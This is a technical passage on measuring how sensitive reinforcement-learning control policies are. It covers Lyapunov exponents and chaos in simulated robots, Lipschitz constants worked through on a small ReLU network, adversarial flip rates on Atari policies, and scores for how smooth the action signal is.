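5. Shrink or stretch each remaining vector back to $10^{-4}$, place the copies accordingly around the undisturbed state, and repeat. After 100 rounds, divide each sum of logarithms by the 1,000 steps.

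With two state variables, and lengths in units of $10^{-4}$, the vectors start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose that ten steps turn them into (3, 4) and (1.28, 1.54). The first now has length 5, which contributes $\ln 5 / 10 = 0.161$ per step. Subtracting the second vector's component along the first leaves (0.08, −0.06), which has length 0.1 and contributes $\ln 0.1 / 10 = -0.230$ per step. The two contributions sum to −0.069, so the area spanned by the vectors has halved even though the first vector has grown fivefold. If every round gave these same rates, the system would count as chaotic.

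When a difference grows only in proportion to time, the true exponent is zero, but the estimate after $t$ steps is still about $\ln t / t$. After 1,000 steps that is 0.007, so an estimate this small is not evidence of exponential growth.

### Seven simulated tasks

Young and Pugeault trained three algorithms on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated machines. SAC and TD3 learn a policy and an action-value function directly from recorded steps, while Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the machine and trains its policy on futures predicted by that model. The tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up and then balancing it, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. They trained three policies per task with each algorithm and averaged each exponent over 20 starting states.

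Without control, every task had an exponent of zero, so the positive exponents seen under control came from the feedback loop. A zero exponent does not indicate success, since an unpowered walker cannot stand. On the point mass and both pole tasks, where the reward favours holding the system in one place, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents and Dreamer V3 produced slightly positive ones. On all four walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced a positive largest exponent and a negative sum of exponents. Rewards also diverged on those four tasks, but not on the simpler ones.

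Dreamer V3's exponent on the walking task was 0.1614. In the formula, $t$ counts control steps, so this is a rate per step and not per second. A difference grows by a factor of $e$ in 1/0.1614, or about 6 steps, a period called the *Lyapunov time*. Growing 10,000-fold takes

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{0.1614} \approx 57 \text{ steps}.$$

At 40 decisions a second, that would be about 1.4 seconds. By then, an initial difference of $10^{-4}$ would have grown to 1, in a mixture of metres, radians and speeds. That is comparable to the body's own movements, so the exponential growth must level off around this point. The time scale is consistent with Young and Pugeault's SAC walker, whose trajectories visibly separated about 50 steps after a tiny change in torso angle.

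### A penalty on diverging futures

To reduce the exponents, Young and Pugeault changed Dreamer V3's training. Its learned model is partly random, so imagining the future several times from the same state gives several different trajectories. They imagined three and added their spread to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dreamer}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S_t) + \operatorname{Var}(H_t)\big].$$

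$S_t$ denotes the predicted states at step $t$, and $H_t$ denotes the model's internal memory. The penalty therefore discourages actions after which small differences would grow. The table shows results for standard Dreamer V3 before each arrow and for the version with the penalty after it. The maximum reward is 1,000.

| Task | Reward | Largest exponent | Steps to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
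| Point mass | 869.5 → 880.5 | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 283 → shrinks |
| Pole, balance | 978.6 → 970.5 | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 370 → 399 |
| Pole, swing up | 781.4 → 866.4 | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 618 → 392 |
| Walker, stand | 973.0 → 961.6 | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 55 → 141 |
| Walker, walk | 948.6 → 950.7 | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 57 → 66 |
| Walker, run | 646.3 → 698.4 | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 68 → 83 |
| Cheetah, run | 737.7 → 675.2 | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 273 → 325 |

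The penalty made one task stable and more than halved the exponent on another. It reduced the exponent by 13% to 18% on the other walker tasks and the cheetah task, and only marginally on pole balancing. The exponent rose on the swing-up task, and reward on the cheetah task fell by 8%.

Young and Pugeault then added random noise to every observation on six of the tasks, using policies that had not been trained on noise. The penalty improved rewards on four tasks and made little difference on standing and the cheetah. These gains did not match the changes in the exponents. The swing-up policies earned more reward under noise although their exponent had risen, and the standing policies gained no reward although their exponent had fallen the most of the six. The standing walker's trajectories did stay closer together under noise. The penalty seems to help, but with three policies per task it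 is hard to attribute the improvement to a lower exponent.

### When the return surface becomes jagged

Diverging trajectories affect the return less than one might expect, because discounting gives later rewards less weight. Wang and colleagues worked out which effect wins. Take two starting states a small distance δ apart and choose units in which the largest possible separation is 1. The trajectories are fully apart after about $T = \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda_1$ steps. From then on their rewards may differ by a fixed amount per step, which discounting scales down by

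$$\gamma^{T} = \delta^{\,\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda_1}.$$

If $\lambda_1$ is below $-\ln\gamma$, discounting shrinks errors faster than feedback grows them, and the difference in return is at most proportional to δ. If $\lambda_1$ is above $-\ln\gamma$, the best general bound is proportional to $\delta^\alpha$, with α less than 1. A return surface that reaches this bound everywhere is fractal, with jags at every scale and no slope that training could follow.

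For γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01005, and all seven exponents for standard Dreamer V3 exceed it. The walking task gives α = 0.062, so placing the robot 10,000 times more accurately would lower the limit on the change in return by a factor of only 1.8. With γ = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.105, and only the exponents for the three walker tasks exceed it.

The theorem gives an upper bound, and a particular task may stay well below it. If every state earns the same reward, the return is constant however far apart the trajectories move. Wang and colleagues note that the return is smooth when the episode has a fixed length and the physics is differentiable, so the return of a 1,000-step episode may be extremely steep without being a true fractal. A system can also reach the bound without being chaotic. One of their examples that does so has the same form as the line-following robot at $k = 0.1$,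 with walls that stop the drift, and its return is infinitely steep exactly on the line.

Wang and colleagues proved the same limit for changes to the policy's parameters with the starting state fixed, the only case their experiments tested. They sampled weights around a random starting point and measured how fast the variance of the return fell as the samples moved closer together. A smooth surface gives a slope of 2 on a logarithmic plot, and an inverted pendulum gave 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43, and the Hopper's slope was also far below 2. These networks had random weights, so the results help explain why training can fail but do not measure how a trained robot responds to a disturbance.

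Sensor errors don't change a policy's weights, but a constant error is equivalent to a change in its biases. If the first layer computes $Wo + b$, a miscalibrated sensor that adds a constant offset $\delta$ to the observation $o$ has the same effect as adding $W\delta$ to $b$, which gives a slightly different policy. In a related result, *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) found that policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change also keep their reward when something disturbs their actions.

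### Maps of where trajectories separate

A single exponent averages over a whole run, but an operator may want to know where a machine is delicate. Finite-time Lyapunov exponents answer this by measuring the growth over a fixed number of steps $T$ from each starting state separately:

$$\sigma(s_0) = \frac{1}{T}\ln\left\|\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_0}\right\|.$$

The norm is the largest factor by which a small difference can grow as the system moves. *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied such maps to a DDPG policy for an agent moving through a flow. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, turned them into safety scores.

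Nasir and Zenati interpret a ridge of high values along an obstacle as a barrier that the policy has learned. They average the exponent over all cells next to obstacles and take a high average to mean a wide safety margin. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because a DQN policy in a grid world with scattered blocks scored 0.0845 before any training and 0.0807 at the end. A high exponent beside an obstacle shows that neighbouring trajectories end up in different places, but some of those places may be unsafe.

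Their search for traps is more convincing. They run the policy from many random starting points and record where the runs end. The first score compares the clusters of endpoints away from the goal with the cluster at the goal. The second weights each cluster by how often runs restarted there still fail to reach the goal. In a grid world with a U-shaped obstacle, the first score was 1.23 and the second 0.07, so most of the clusters were places the robot passed through. For a ready-made lunar lander policy, both scores were 3.9, so no restarted run reached the goal. That test covered only starting states with zero speed and no tilt, a small part of the lander's eight-dimensional state space.

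The maps also yield a guarantee. If σ is at most $\sigma_{\max}$ throughout a convex region, two starting states in it that differ by less than $\varepsilon_T\,e^{-\sigma_{\max}T}$ will differ by less than $\varepsilon_T$ after $T$ steps. For a trained pendulum policy, with $\sigma_{\max} = 0.7158$, $T = 20$ and $\varepsilon_T = 0.05$, the starting states must differ by less than $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$. A 16-bit angle sensor resolves angles only to about $10^{-4}$ radians, which is more than 3,000 times as large. The guarantee is so narrow because it assumes that every starting state undergoes the worst stretching found anywhere in the region.

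### Chaos is not the same as danger

Trajectories can separate without any failure. If two identical walkers take 1.00 and 1.01 steps per second, after 100 seconds they are one step apart, with opposite legs forward, so their states differ greatly although both are upright. This phase difference grows in proportion to time, so the Lyapunov exponent is zero. If the step timing is irregular, the exponent can be positive even while the torso stays at a safe height.

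Human walking is an example. *Does variability of footfall kinematics correlate with dynamic stability* describes it as chaotic, and most people rarely fall. Researchers have tried to use the exponent to distinguish people who fall from those who don't, but according to *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures*, its accuracy is 80% at best. A systematic review, *Quantifying Dynamic Balance in Young, Elderly and Parkinson's Individuals*, found conflicting results on whether an unsteady walking surface raises the exponent. Ihlen, van Schooten and colleagues (2017), in *Fractional Stability of Trunk Acceleration Dynamics of Daily-Life Walking*, question the assumption that differences between strides grow exponentially.

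Young and Pugeault (2026) argue in *GIFT* that chaos arises when the reward leaves part of the body unconstrained. For example, their simulated humanoid's walking reward covers only the height, angle and speed of the torso. To prevent chaos, they first record a trained policy from 128 starting positions and keep the best run. They then train the policy further, rewarding it only for staying close to that run and moving along it.

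| Humanoid task | SAC: reward, exponent | SAC after GIFT: reward, exponent | PPO: reward, exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 937, 0.065 | 962, 0.006 | 84, 0.012 |
| Walk | 920, 0.192 | 940, 0.003 | 28, 0.012 |
| Run | 282, 0.206 | 346, 0.004 | 12, 0.010 |

Young and Pugeault report that chaotic motion often made the SAC humanoid fall, and that rewards rose once the exponents had dropped. Yet the SAC walker earned 920 out of 1,000 with one of the highest exponents in the table, while the PPO humanoids had low exponents and earned almost nothing. A low exponent can mean that a robot fails in the same way every time. The remedy also worked far better for SAC than for PPO. For PPO policies, including those for the two-legged walker, it reduced the exponent by a factor of about three at most, and on one task the exponent rose.

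A positive Lyapunov exponent rules out long-range prediction of a single run. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats the Lyapunov time as the limit beyond which such predictions lose their meaning, and recommends learning the whole distribution of returns instead. For the same reason, one successful test run is weak evidence that the next run from almost the same start will succeed. Young and Pugeault (2024) go further and conclude that nobody can guarantee the worst-case performance of a chaotic system. That does not follow, because a proof that the torso never drops below a certain height would not need to predict where the legs are.

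The exponent also describes a single displacement of the machine followed by correct readings, not a faulty sensor. A single wrong reading fits this description from the next step onwards if the policy has no memory. Some policies carry a memory from step to step, so the error can outlast the wrong reading. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), disturbed memories mostly returned to their usual cycle in maze tasks, but in two video games they sometimes took a long time to return.

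A persistent sensor error adds a new disturbance at every step, and the exponent does not measure the size of these disturbances. The line-following robot has an exponent of −0.105 at both $k = 0.3$ and $k = 2.1$, so the two controllers are equally stable by that measure. But the same sensor can push the robot 3ε off the line at $k = 0.3$ and 21ε at $k = 2.1$.

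## Measuring how much the action changes

Unlike the line-following controller with its fixed gain $k$, a neural network has a sensitivity that varies with the observation and with the direction of the error, so any single figure leaves something out. Two correct calculations for the same network can differ by a factor of three, as a network small enough to work by hand shows. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

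$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2).$$

### Ratios and slopes

The simplest measure needs only the ability to run the policy. A tester perturbs an observation many times, divides each change in the action by the size of the perturbation, and keeps the largest ratio:

$$\hat L(o) = \max_i \frac{\|\pi(o+\delta_i) - \pi(o)\|}{\|\delta_i\|}.$$

At the point (1, 1), both units output 3, so the action is 0. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 changes the action by 0.1, so the ratio of action change to input change is 1. Raising both inputs by 0.1 does not change the action. Raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 each moves the input a distance of 0.141 and changes the action by 0.2, a ratio of 1.41.

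Each trial takes one run of the network, but random trials easily miss the worst direction when there are many inputs. For a linear output and 28,224 pixels, the steepest of 1,000 random directions typically has only about 2% of the maximum slope. The step size also matters, because in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic a perturbation of a millionth can produce a ratio that is partly rounding error, while a large perturbation can step over a narrow spike.

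The *Jacobian* measures sensitivity without a search for a direction. It is the matrix of slopes $J_{ij} = \partial a_i / \partial o_j$, one for each pair of action and input, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can multiply a tiny input change. At (1, 1) both units are active, so the formula reduces to $a = x_1 - x_2$, the slopes are 1 and −1, and the L2 norm is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. Standard software gets the slopes from one backward pass per action output, which takes little compute for a robot with a handful of motors.

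A Jacobian describes only an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, so it is misleading near a point where the action switches abruptly. For example, the policy $a = \tanh(100x)$, with $x$ in metres, has an output close to 1 at $x$ = 5 cm. The slope there is 0.018 per metre, which predicts that a 10 cm error will change the output by only 0.002. But an error that moves $x$ to −5 cm changes it by 2, from full speed ahead to full reverse. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action is the extreme case, because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

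One remedy is to compute the slope at many states and map it. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) did this for a pendulum, over all combinations of angle and speed. The map of an ordinary policy showed sharp changes in the action, and under attack that policy could not hold the pendulum upright. With a policy whose slope was limited, the pendulum wobbled only slightly.

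For algorithms such as TD3, a second way to bound the slope $L$ uses the *critic*, the learned action-value function that the policy is trained to maximize. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) derives the limit $L \le M/\mu$, where $M$ is how fast the critic's slope with respect to the action changes as the state changes, and $\mu$ is how sharply the value curves down around the best action. With $M = 2$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the preferred action moves by at most 4 per unit change in state. If the peak is flatter, with $\mu = 0.1$, the limit rises to 20.

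This helps to explain why policies become steep, but it does not reliably show how steep a given policy is. *POISE* (2026) tested a related formula on ordinary TD3 critics for six simulated tasks. The formula's conditions, chiefly that the critic has a smooth peak inside the permitted range of actions, held in at most 25% of states on five of the tasks. The formula also describes the action the critic rates highest, which may differ from the action the policy takes. Across 150 critics, the formula's rank correlation with the change in the executed action averaged 0.60, compared with 0.64 for a cruder measure that ignores curvature.

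### Local, global and guaranteed

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, sets out how the slope relates to the Lipschitz constant. The *local* Lipschitz constant at a point is the norm of the Jacobian there, and the *global* constant is the largest local one:

$$L = \sup_{o \ne o'} \frac{\|\pi(o) - \pi(o')\|}{\|o - o'\|} = \sup_o \|J(o)\|.$$

This holds for smooth functions, and for ReLU networks if one ignores the kinks. The hand-worked network has four regions, depending on which units are active. The gradient norm is 1.41 when both units are active and 0 when neither is. When only the first is active, as at (1, −1), the slopes with respect to the two inputs are 2 and 1, so the norm is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The norm is the same when only the second is active. The global constant is the largest of these norms, 2.24.

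Checking every region becomes impractical as networks grow. The Turtlebot's 32 hidden units allow up to $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, on-off patterns, although many cannot occur. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks.

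Multiplying the layers' gains always gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but the bound can be loose. Suppose the first layer's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so it stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3, and the second layer subtracts one unit from the other, which has a gain of $\sqrt{2}$. The product is 4.24, nearly twice the true constant, because the change that the first layer triples is identical in both units and the second layer cancels it.

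A tester looking for problems would use the local figure, 1.41 here, at the states the robot visits. Someone writing a proof needs a figure that the network cannot exceed, so they would use 2.24 if it is feasible to compute and 4.24 otherwise. A designer often works with the product as well, because it depends only on the weights and each layer can be adjusted separately. For example, *TACO* (2025) computes the largest stretch of every layer of a flight policy after each training update.

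Designers also use this product to compare networks, which is riskier because a network with a lower upper bound is not necessarily less sensitive. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the product for networks that adjust an aircraft controller to a changing parameter. It fell from 28.38 to 3.73 across four versions of one design, and the versions with lower values tracked their targets better. These values bound sensitivity to the parameter, not to the sensor readings.

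The global constant also depends on the range of inputs, so that range needs to be stated. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are lidar distances, they cannot be negative, so both units stay active and the steeper regions never occur. The true constant over the permitted inputs is then 1.41.

### Why the bounds drift apart

Sampling and search give lower bounds on sensitivity, because they may miss the worst case. Norm products and relaxations give upper bounds. Relaxations replace the exact behaviour of each ReLU with a looser description that is easier to solve. Their bounds are usually closer to the true value than norm products but take more computation.

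The gap between the two kinds tends to widen with depth. *TACO* limits every layer to the same constant $k_{\text{Lip}}$, so its bound for $L$ layers contains the factor $k_{\text{Lip}}^L$, but the true constant need not grow with that factor. Suppose one layer doubles the first input and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each pair of layers then leaves positive inputs unchanged. After ten layers the true constant is still 1, but the product of the layers' constants is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Depth can also multiply the number of linear regions, so a search can more easily miss the steepest one.

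### Units change every figure

The table shows the same network at the same physical point after a change of units. In the middle column, only $x_1$ is in decimetres.

| L2 measure | Both in metres | $x_1$ in decimetres | Both in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope at (1 m, 1 m) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.014 |
| Global constant | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0.022 |
| Product of layer norms | 4.24 | 3.17 | 0.042 |

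Changing the units of both inputs divides the slopes and the global constant by 100. Changing only one also changes their ratio, so the global constant goes from 1.6 times the local slope to twice the local slope. The norm then has to be recomputed from the separate slopes because it can't be converted directly. Rescaling the output matters just as much, since a command in percent has 100 times the slope of the same command as a fraction. The bound in *TACO* therefore includes the scaling of its 26 inputs and four outputs as separate factors.

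Comparisons between tasks are unreliable for the same reason. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) estimated the constants of policies trained by imitation. The estimates ranged from 0.22 to 1.33 on an object-pushing task and from 11.4 to 15.4 on a set of kitchen tasks. Because the inputs and actions differ, these figures do not show that the kitchen policies are ten times as fragile. Dividing each input by its sensor's typical error makes the slope easier to interpret, because it then measures the change in action for one typical error.

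### Policies that output probabilities

When a policy outputs probabilities, the tester compares two distributions: $p$ for the correct observation and $q$ for the perturbed one. The two usual measures are total variation and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to any set of actions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. KL divergence has no upper limit, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Both take little compute when there are only a few possible actions.

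Total variation and KL depend heavily on how the policy turns scores into probabilities. The usual rule, *softmax*, makes each probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q(o,a)}$, so a larger λ favours the top-scoring action more strongly. Suppose forward scores 0.03 higher than left, a sensor error reverses the difference, and the third action has negligible probability. With λ = 1, the probability of forward falls from 50.75% to 49.25%, the total variation is 0.015 and the KL is 0.00045. With λ = 100, the probability falls from 95% to 5%, the total variation is 0.91 and the KL is 2.7. If the robot always takes the top-scoring action, the total variation is 1, so testing the softmax probabilities would understate how much its behaviour changes.

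Nair proved that softmax changes the probabilities by at most λ/2 times the change in the scores, in any standard norm. So if a network's scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, its probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of at most $\lambda L/2$. In a cart-pole experiment with λ = 4, perturbing the scores gave a ratio of probability change to score change of 1.9996, against the limit of 2, which confirms that the softmax factor is tight. The experiment used an untrained agent and did not perturb its observations, so it does not measure $L$.

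For continuous actions drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a shift of the centre from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A shift of 0.54 in the mean speed command gives a KL divergence of 0.58 if the standard deviation σ is 0.5, and 58 if σ is 0.05. Training often narrows the action distribution, so the KL divergence can rise a hundredfold even when the mean shifts by the same amount. For a policy that will run without randomness, the shift in the mean is the relevant measure.

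Measures with an upper limit barely distinguish between large shifts of different sizes. With σ = 0.05, total variation is practically 1 for a shift of 0.54 and for a shift of 2. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) identify this problem in the Hellinger distance, which also has a maximum of 1 and hardly increases once two distributions barely overlap, so they use KL instead. They also point out that averaging over states gives too little weight to the few worst ones.

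*Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies* (2021) combines a worst case with an average. At each state the policy visits, it takes the largest divergence $D$ for any perturbation within ε, and then averages over states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\|\tilde s - s\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid \tilde s)\big)\Big].$$

Finding the largest change in action requires a search at every state, and an incomplete search makes the policy look smoother than it is. Ten dangerous states among 10,000 stable ones barely change the average, so the highest values are worth examining separately.

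### Counting flips and finding the smallest one

For a policy with a few discrete actions, the most direct measure is the share of tested states in which a perturbation changes the chosen action:

$$F(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(o_i+\delta_i) \ne \pi(o_i)\big], \qquad \|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The bracket equals 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. A flip rate means little without the perturbation budget, the source of the states, and whether the perturbations were random or found by search. For continuous actions, the tester must also choose how large a change counts as a flip.

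Testing a random perturbation takes two runs of the network per state, but finding rare flips takes many states. If 1,000 independent states produce no flips, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At ten decisions a second, that would average one flip every 33 seconds. Consecutive states from one episode resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent states. The flip rate also includes harmless flips, while the Adversarial Rate counts only violations of a safety property.

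A flip rate applies to one budget. The smallest perturbation that flips the action shows how much margin each state has:

$$\rho(o) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \pi(o+\delta) \ne \pi(o)\}.$$

Suppose the hand-worked network steers a robot left when $a$ is positive and right when it is negative. At (1.2, 1.0), $a$ is 0.2 and the local slope is 1.41, so the nearest point where $a$ is zero is (1.1, 1.1), at a Euclidean distance of 0.2/1.41 = 0.141. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance is 0.1.

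*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) describes two methods for finding the smallest perturbation that changes the action. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current point, jumps to the nearest boundary of that linear version, and repeats. Here the first jump lands where two actions tie, because the network is linear in that area. The Carlini-Wagner method takes many steps per state to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared length and a term that favours a change of action.

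If a search finds an input change that flips the action, the smallest such change is at most that size. An upper bound on the slope implies that the smallest change is at least the action value divided by that bound. Search therefore gives the upper bound for this measure and the slope gives the lower one, the reverse of their earlier roles. The table applies both bounds to the point (1.2, 1.0).

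| Method | Lipschitz constant | Smallest flipping perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Changing $x_1$ only | at least 1.00 | at most 0.200 |
| Following the gradient | at least 1.41 | at most 0.141 |
| Checking every region | exactly 2.24 | at least 0.089 |
| Product of layer norms | at most 4.24 | at least 0.047 |

The norm product guarantees only a third of the true margin, which is inconvenient but safe. Reporting the margin as 0.200 would be dangerous because it would overstate the true margin.

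### Locating unstable directions and moments

A flip rate of 5% does not tell an engineer which inputs or which moments are responsible. Korkmaz's method addresses both. For a state $s$ with best action $a^*(s)$, it looks for the direction $w$ of length 1 in which a step of size ε most increases the advantage of the new best action over the old one:

$$v = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\Big[\max_a Q(s+\varepsilon w, a) - Q\big(s+\varepsilon w, a^*(s)\big)\Big].$$

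Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation, so Korkmaz approximates $v$ by the gradient $g$ of $-\ln \pi(a^*(s))$, the direction in which the softmax probability of the current action falls fastest. With two actions and λ = 1, the length of $g$ is the slope of the score difference multiplied by the probability of the other action. That probability is 0.49 if the scores differ by 0.03 and 0.05 if they differ by 3. A high value can therefore mean either that the score difference changes steeply with the input or that the two scores are close. A confident choice gives a low value even where the slope is steep, so the measure could miss states where a small attack eliminates a strong preference.

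To summarise the gradients $g_i$ from many states, Korkmaz averages the matrices $g_i g_i^\top$ and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the single direction that best matches all the gradients. If the gradient is (1, −1) in one state and (2, 1) in another, the result is about (0.96, 0.29), which lies mostly along the first input. For an Atari policy, the direction has the same shape as the screen, so it can be displayed as an image. In Pong, it highlighted the strip where the paddle moves.

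A *correlation quotient* then compares two sets of states. It is the first set's average squared gradient along the second set's main direction, divided by the first set's average squared gradient along its own main direction. A value of 1 means that the first set is as sensitive along the second set's main direction as along its own.

| Second set of states | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
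|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another normal run | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Blurred screen | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Attacks and image changes clearly shift the input directions to which a policy is sensitive. Part of the shift may be indirect, because a policy that receives altered screens plays differently and reaches other states. In Pong, even the directions from two normal runs only half match, so a few episodes of that game give only a rough estimate.

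The moments come from the length of $g$ at each step of an episode. Korkmaz compared ordinary policies with policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to resist perturbations. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the resistant policies' sensitivity jumped much more from state to state. Their sensitive pixels were also concentrated in small, separate patches, in different places from those of the ordinary policies. The plotted lengths are standardised, so they don't show which policy is more sensitive overall, but the large jumps are still a reason to distrust a low average sensitivity.

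All of these measures consider changes that are small under a norm. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that changes designed without knowledge of the policy did more damage than optimised perturbations, while looking more like the original image. Korkmaz's later experiments use the same kinds of change, including slight rotation, blur and altered contrast. A slight rotation moves every edge on the screen, so the change can exceed the L2 limit of a typical test.

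### Roughness of the action signal

Other measures use only the recorded commands, not the inputs. The simplest is the *increment* $a_t - a_{t-1}$. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, prefer it to a Lipschitz constant for aircraft because it relates directly to how fast an actuator can move. If a control surface can turn at up to 60° per second and the controller runs at 100 Hz, the surface cannot follow an increment above 0.6°.

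If roughness is measured by the increments between consecutive actions, a steady, necessary turn registers as rough. The second difference, $a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1}$, avoids this because it is zero when the action changes at a constant rate. For example, it is 0 for the commands 0, 1, 2 and −2 for the commands 0, 1, 0. Kwak and Hwang (2026) base a training penalty on the second difference in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*.

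The most common published score comes from Mysore and colleagues, whose training method is called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness). They split the command signal into $n$ frequencies $f_i$ with amplitudes $M_i$ and weight each amplitude by its frequency:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i,$$

where $f_s$ is the number of decisions per second. Lower is smoother. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and needs no access to the network, but the score mixes size with speed. Over 200 steps at 50 Hz, with 100 frequencies, a jitter of amplitude 0.05 at 20 Hz scores 0.0004. So does a deliberate sweep of amplitude 0.5 at 2 Hz. A change in the units of the command changes the score as well, and Mysore and colleagues warn against comparing scores between problems.

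Even scores for the same problem may not be comparable. For the SAC algorithm on the pendulum task, Mysore and colleagues report 0.009, *POISE* 0.51, and Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 0.98. The last two report identical average returns of −149.3. Training settings account for some of the spread, but the formulas differ too. *POISE* uses

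$$sm = \frac{2}{T^2}\sum_{f} f\,|\hat a_f|,$$

with $f$ in cycles per episode of $T$ steps and $\hat a_f$ the unscaled Fourier sum. For the 20 Hz jitter this gives 0.02, which is 50 times the CAPS figure. It also depends on the length of the episode. Purely random jitter with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores about 0.31 over 200 steps and 0.70 over 1,000, so a walking robot that falls early can appear smoother than one that stays up.

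A ratio does not depend on units. *Athena-WBC* (2026) compares controllers for a humanoid robot by the share of the action signal's energy at high frequencies, measured separately for each motion clip. Without smoothing, this share was higher than the reference controller's on 4,309 of 4,319 clips. Counting clips shows whether an improvement is general or comes from a few extreme cases. However, the cut-off frequency is arbitrary, and a robot that stands almost still can have a high ratio because of a harmless tremor.

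### Smooth over time, sensitive to inputs

A policy can produce a smooth command signal and still be sensitive to sensor errors. If both inputs of the hand-worked network rise together from 1 to 2, the action stays at 0, so every measure of roughness is zero. But the slope is still 1.41 in a direction in which the inputs never moved. Independent sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each input would make the action jitter by 0.028.

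A policy that is smooth over its inputs can still produce commands that are not smooth over time. With a slope of only 0.1, for example, the command changes by 1 at every step if the state moves by 10 each step. Kwak and Hwang define smoothness over inputs as a limit on the change in action relative to the distance between two states, and smoothness over time as a limit on the change in action per step, however far the state has moved.

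Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, attributed fluctuating actions to a high Lipschitz constant, and Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, named observation noise as a second cause. Ahn and colleagues put the two together. If the policy receives the state $s$ plus noise $e$,

$$\left\|\frac{da}{dt}\right\| \le \left\|J\,\frac{ds}{dt}\right\| + \|J\|\,\left\|\frac{de}{dt}\right\|.$$

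The first term depends on the slope along the path the system takes, and the second on the slope in the worst direction. A test without sensor noise measures only the first.

In Mysore and colleagues' drone experiments, control signals were much rougher in flight than in simulation. On their smoothness score, where lower is smoother, a policy trained only for smoothness over time went from 0.000056 in simulation to 0.0011 in flight, and one trained only for smoothness over inputs went from 0.000021 to 0.00037. Mysore and colleagues expected the first policy to suffer more from the move to real hardware. It was three times as rough as the second in flight, but the two scores rose by similar factors, about 20 and 18. The score also did not rank the drones by power use. The input-smoothed policy drew slightly less current than the full CAPS policy, although its signal was twice as rough.

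Ahn and colleagues proved a partial link between the two kinds of smoothness. Let $L_T$ be the average squared change in action from one step to the next, and $L_S$ the average squared difference between the actions in two states that lead to the same next state. Then

$$L_S \le 2L_T,$$

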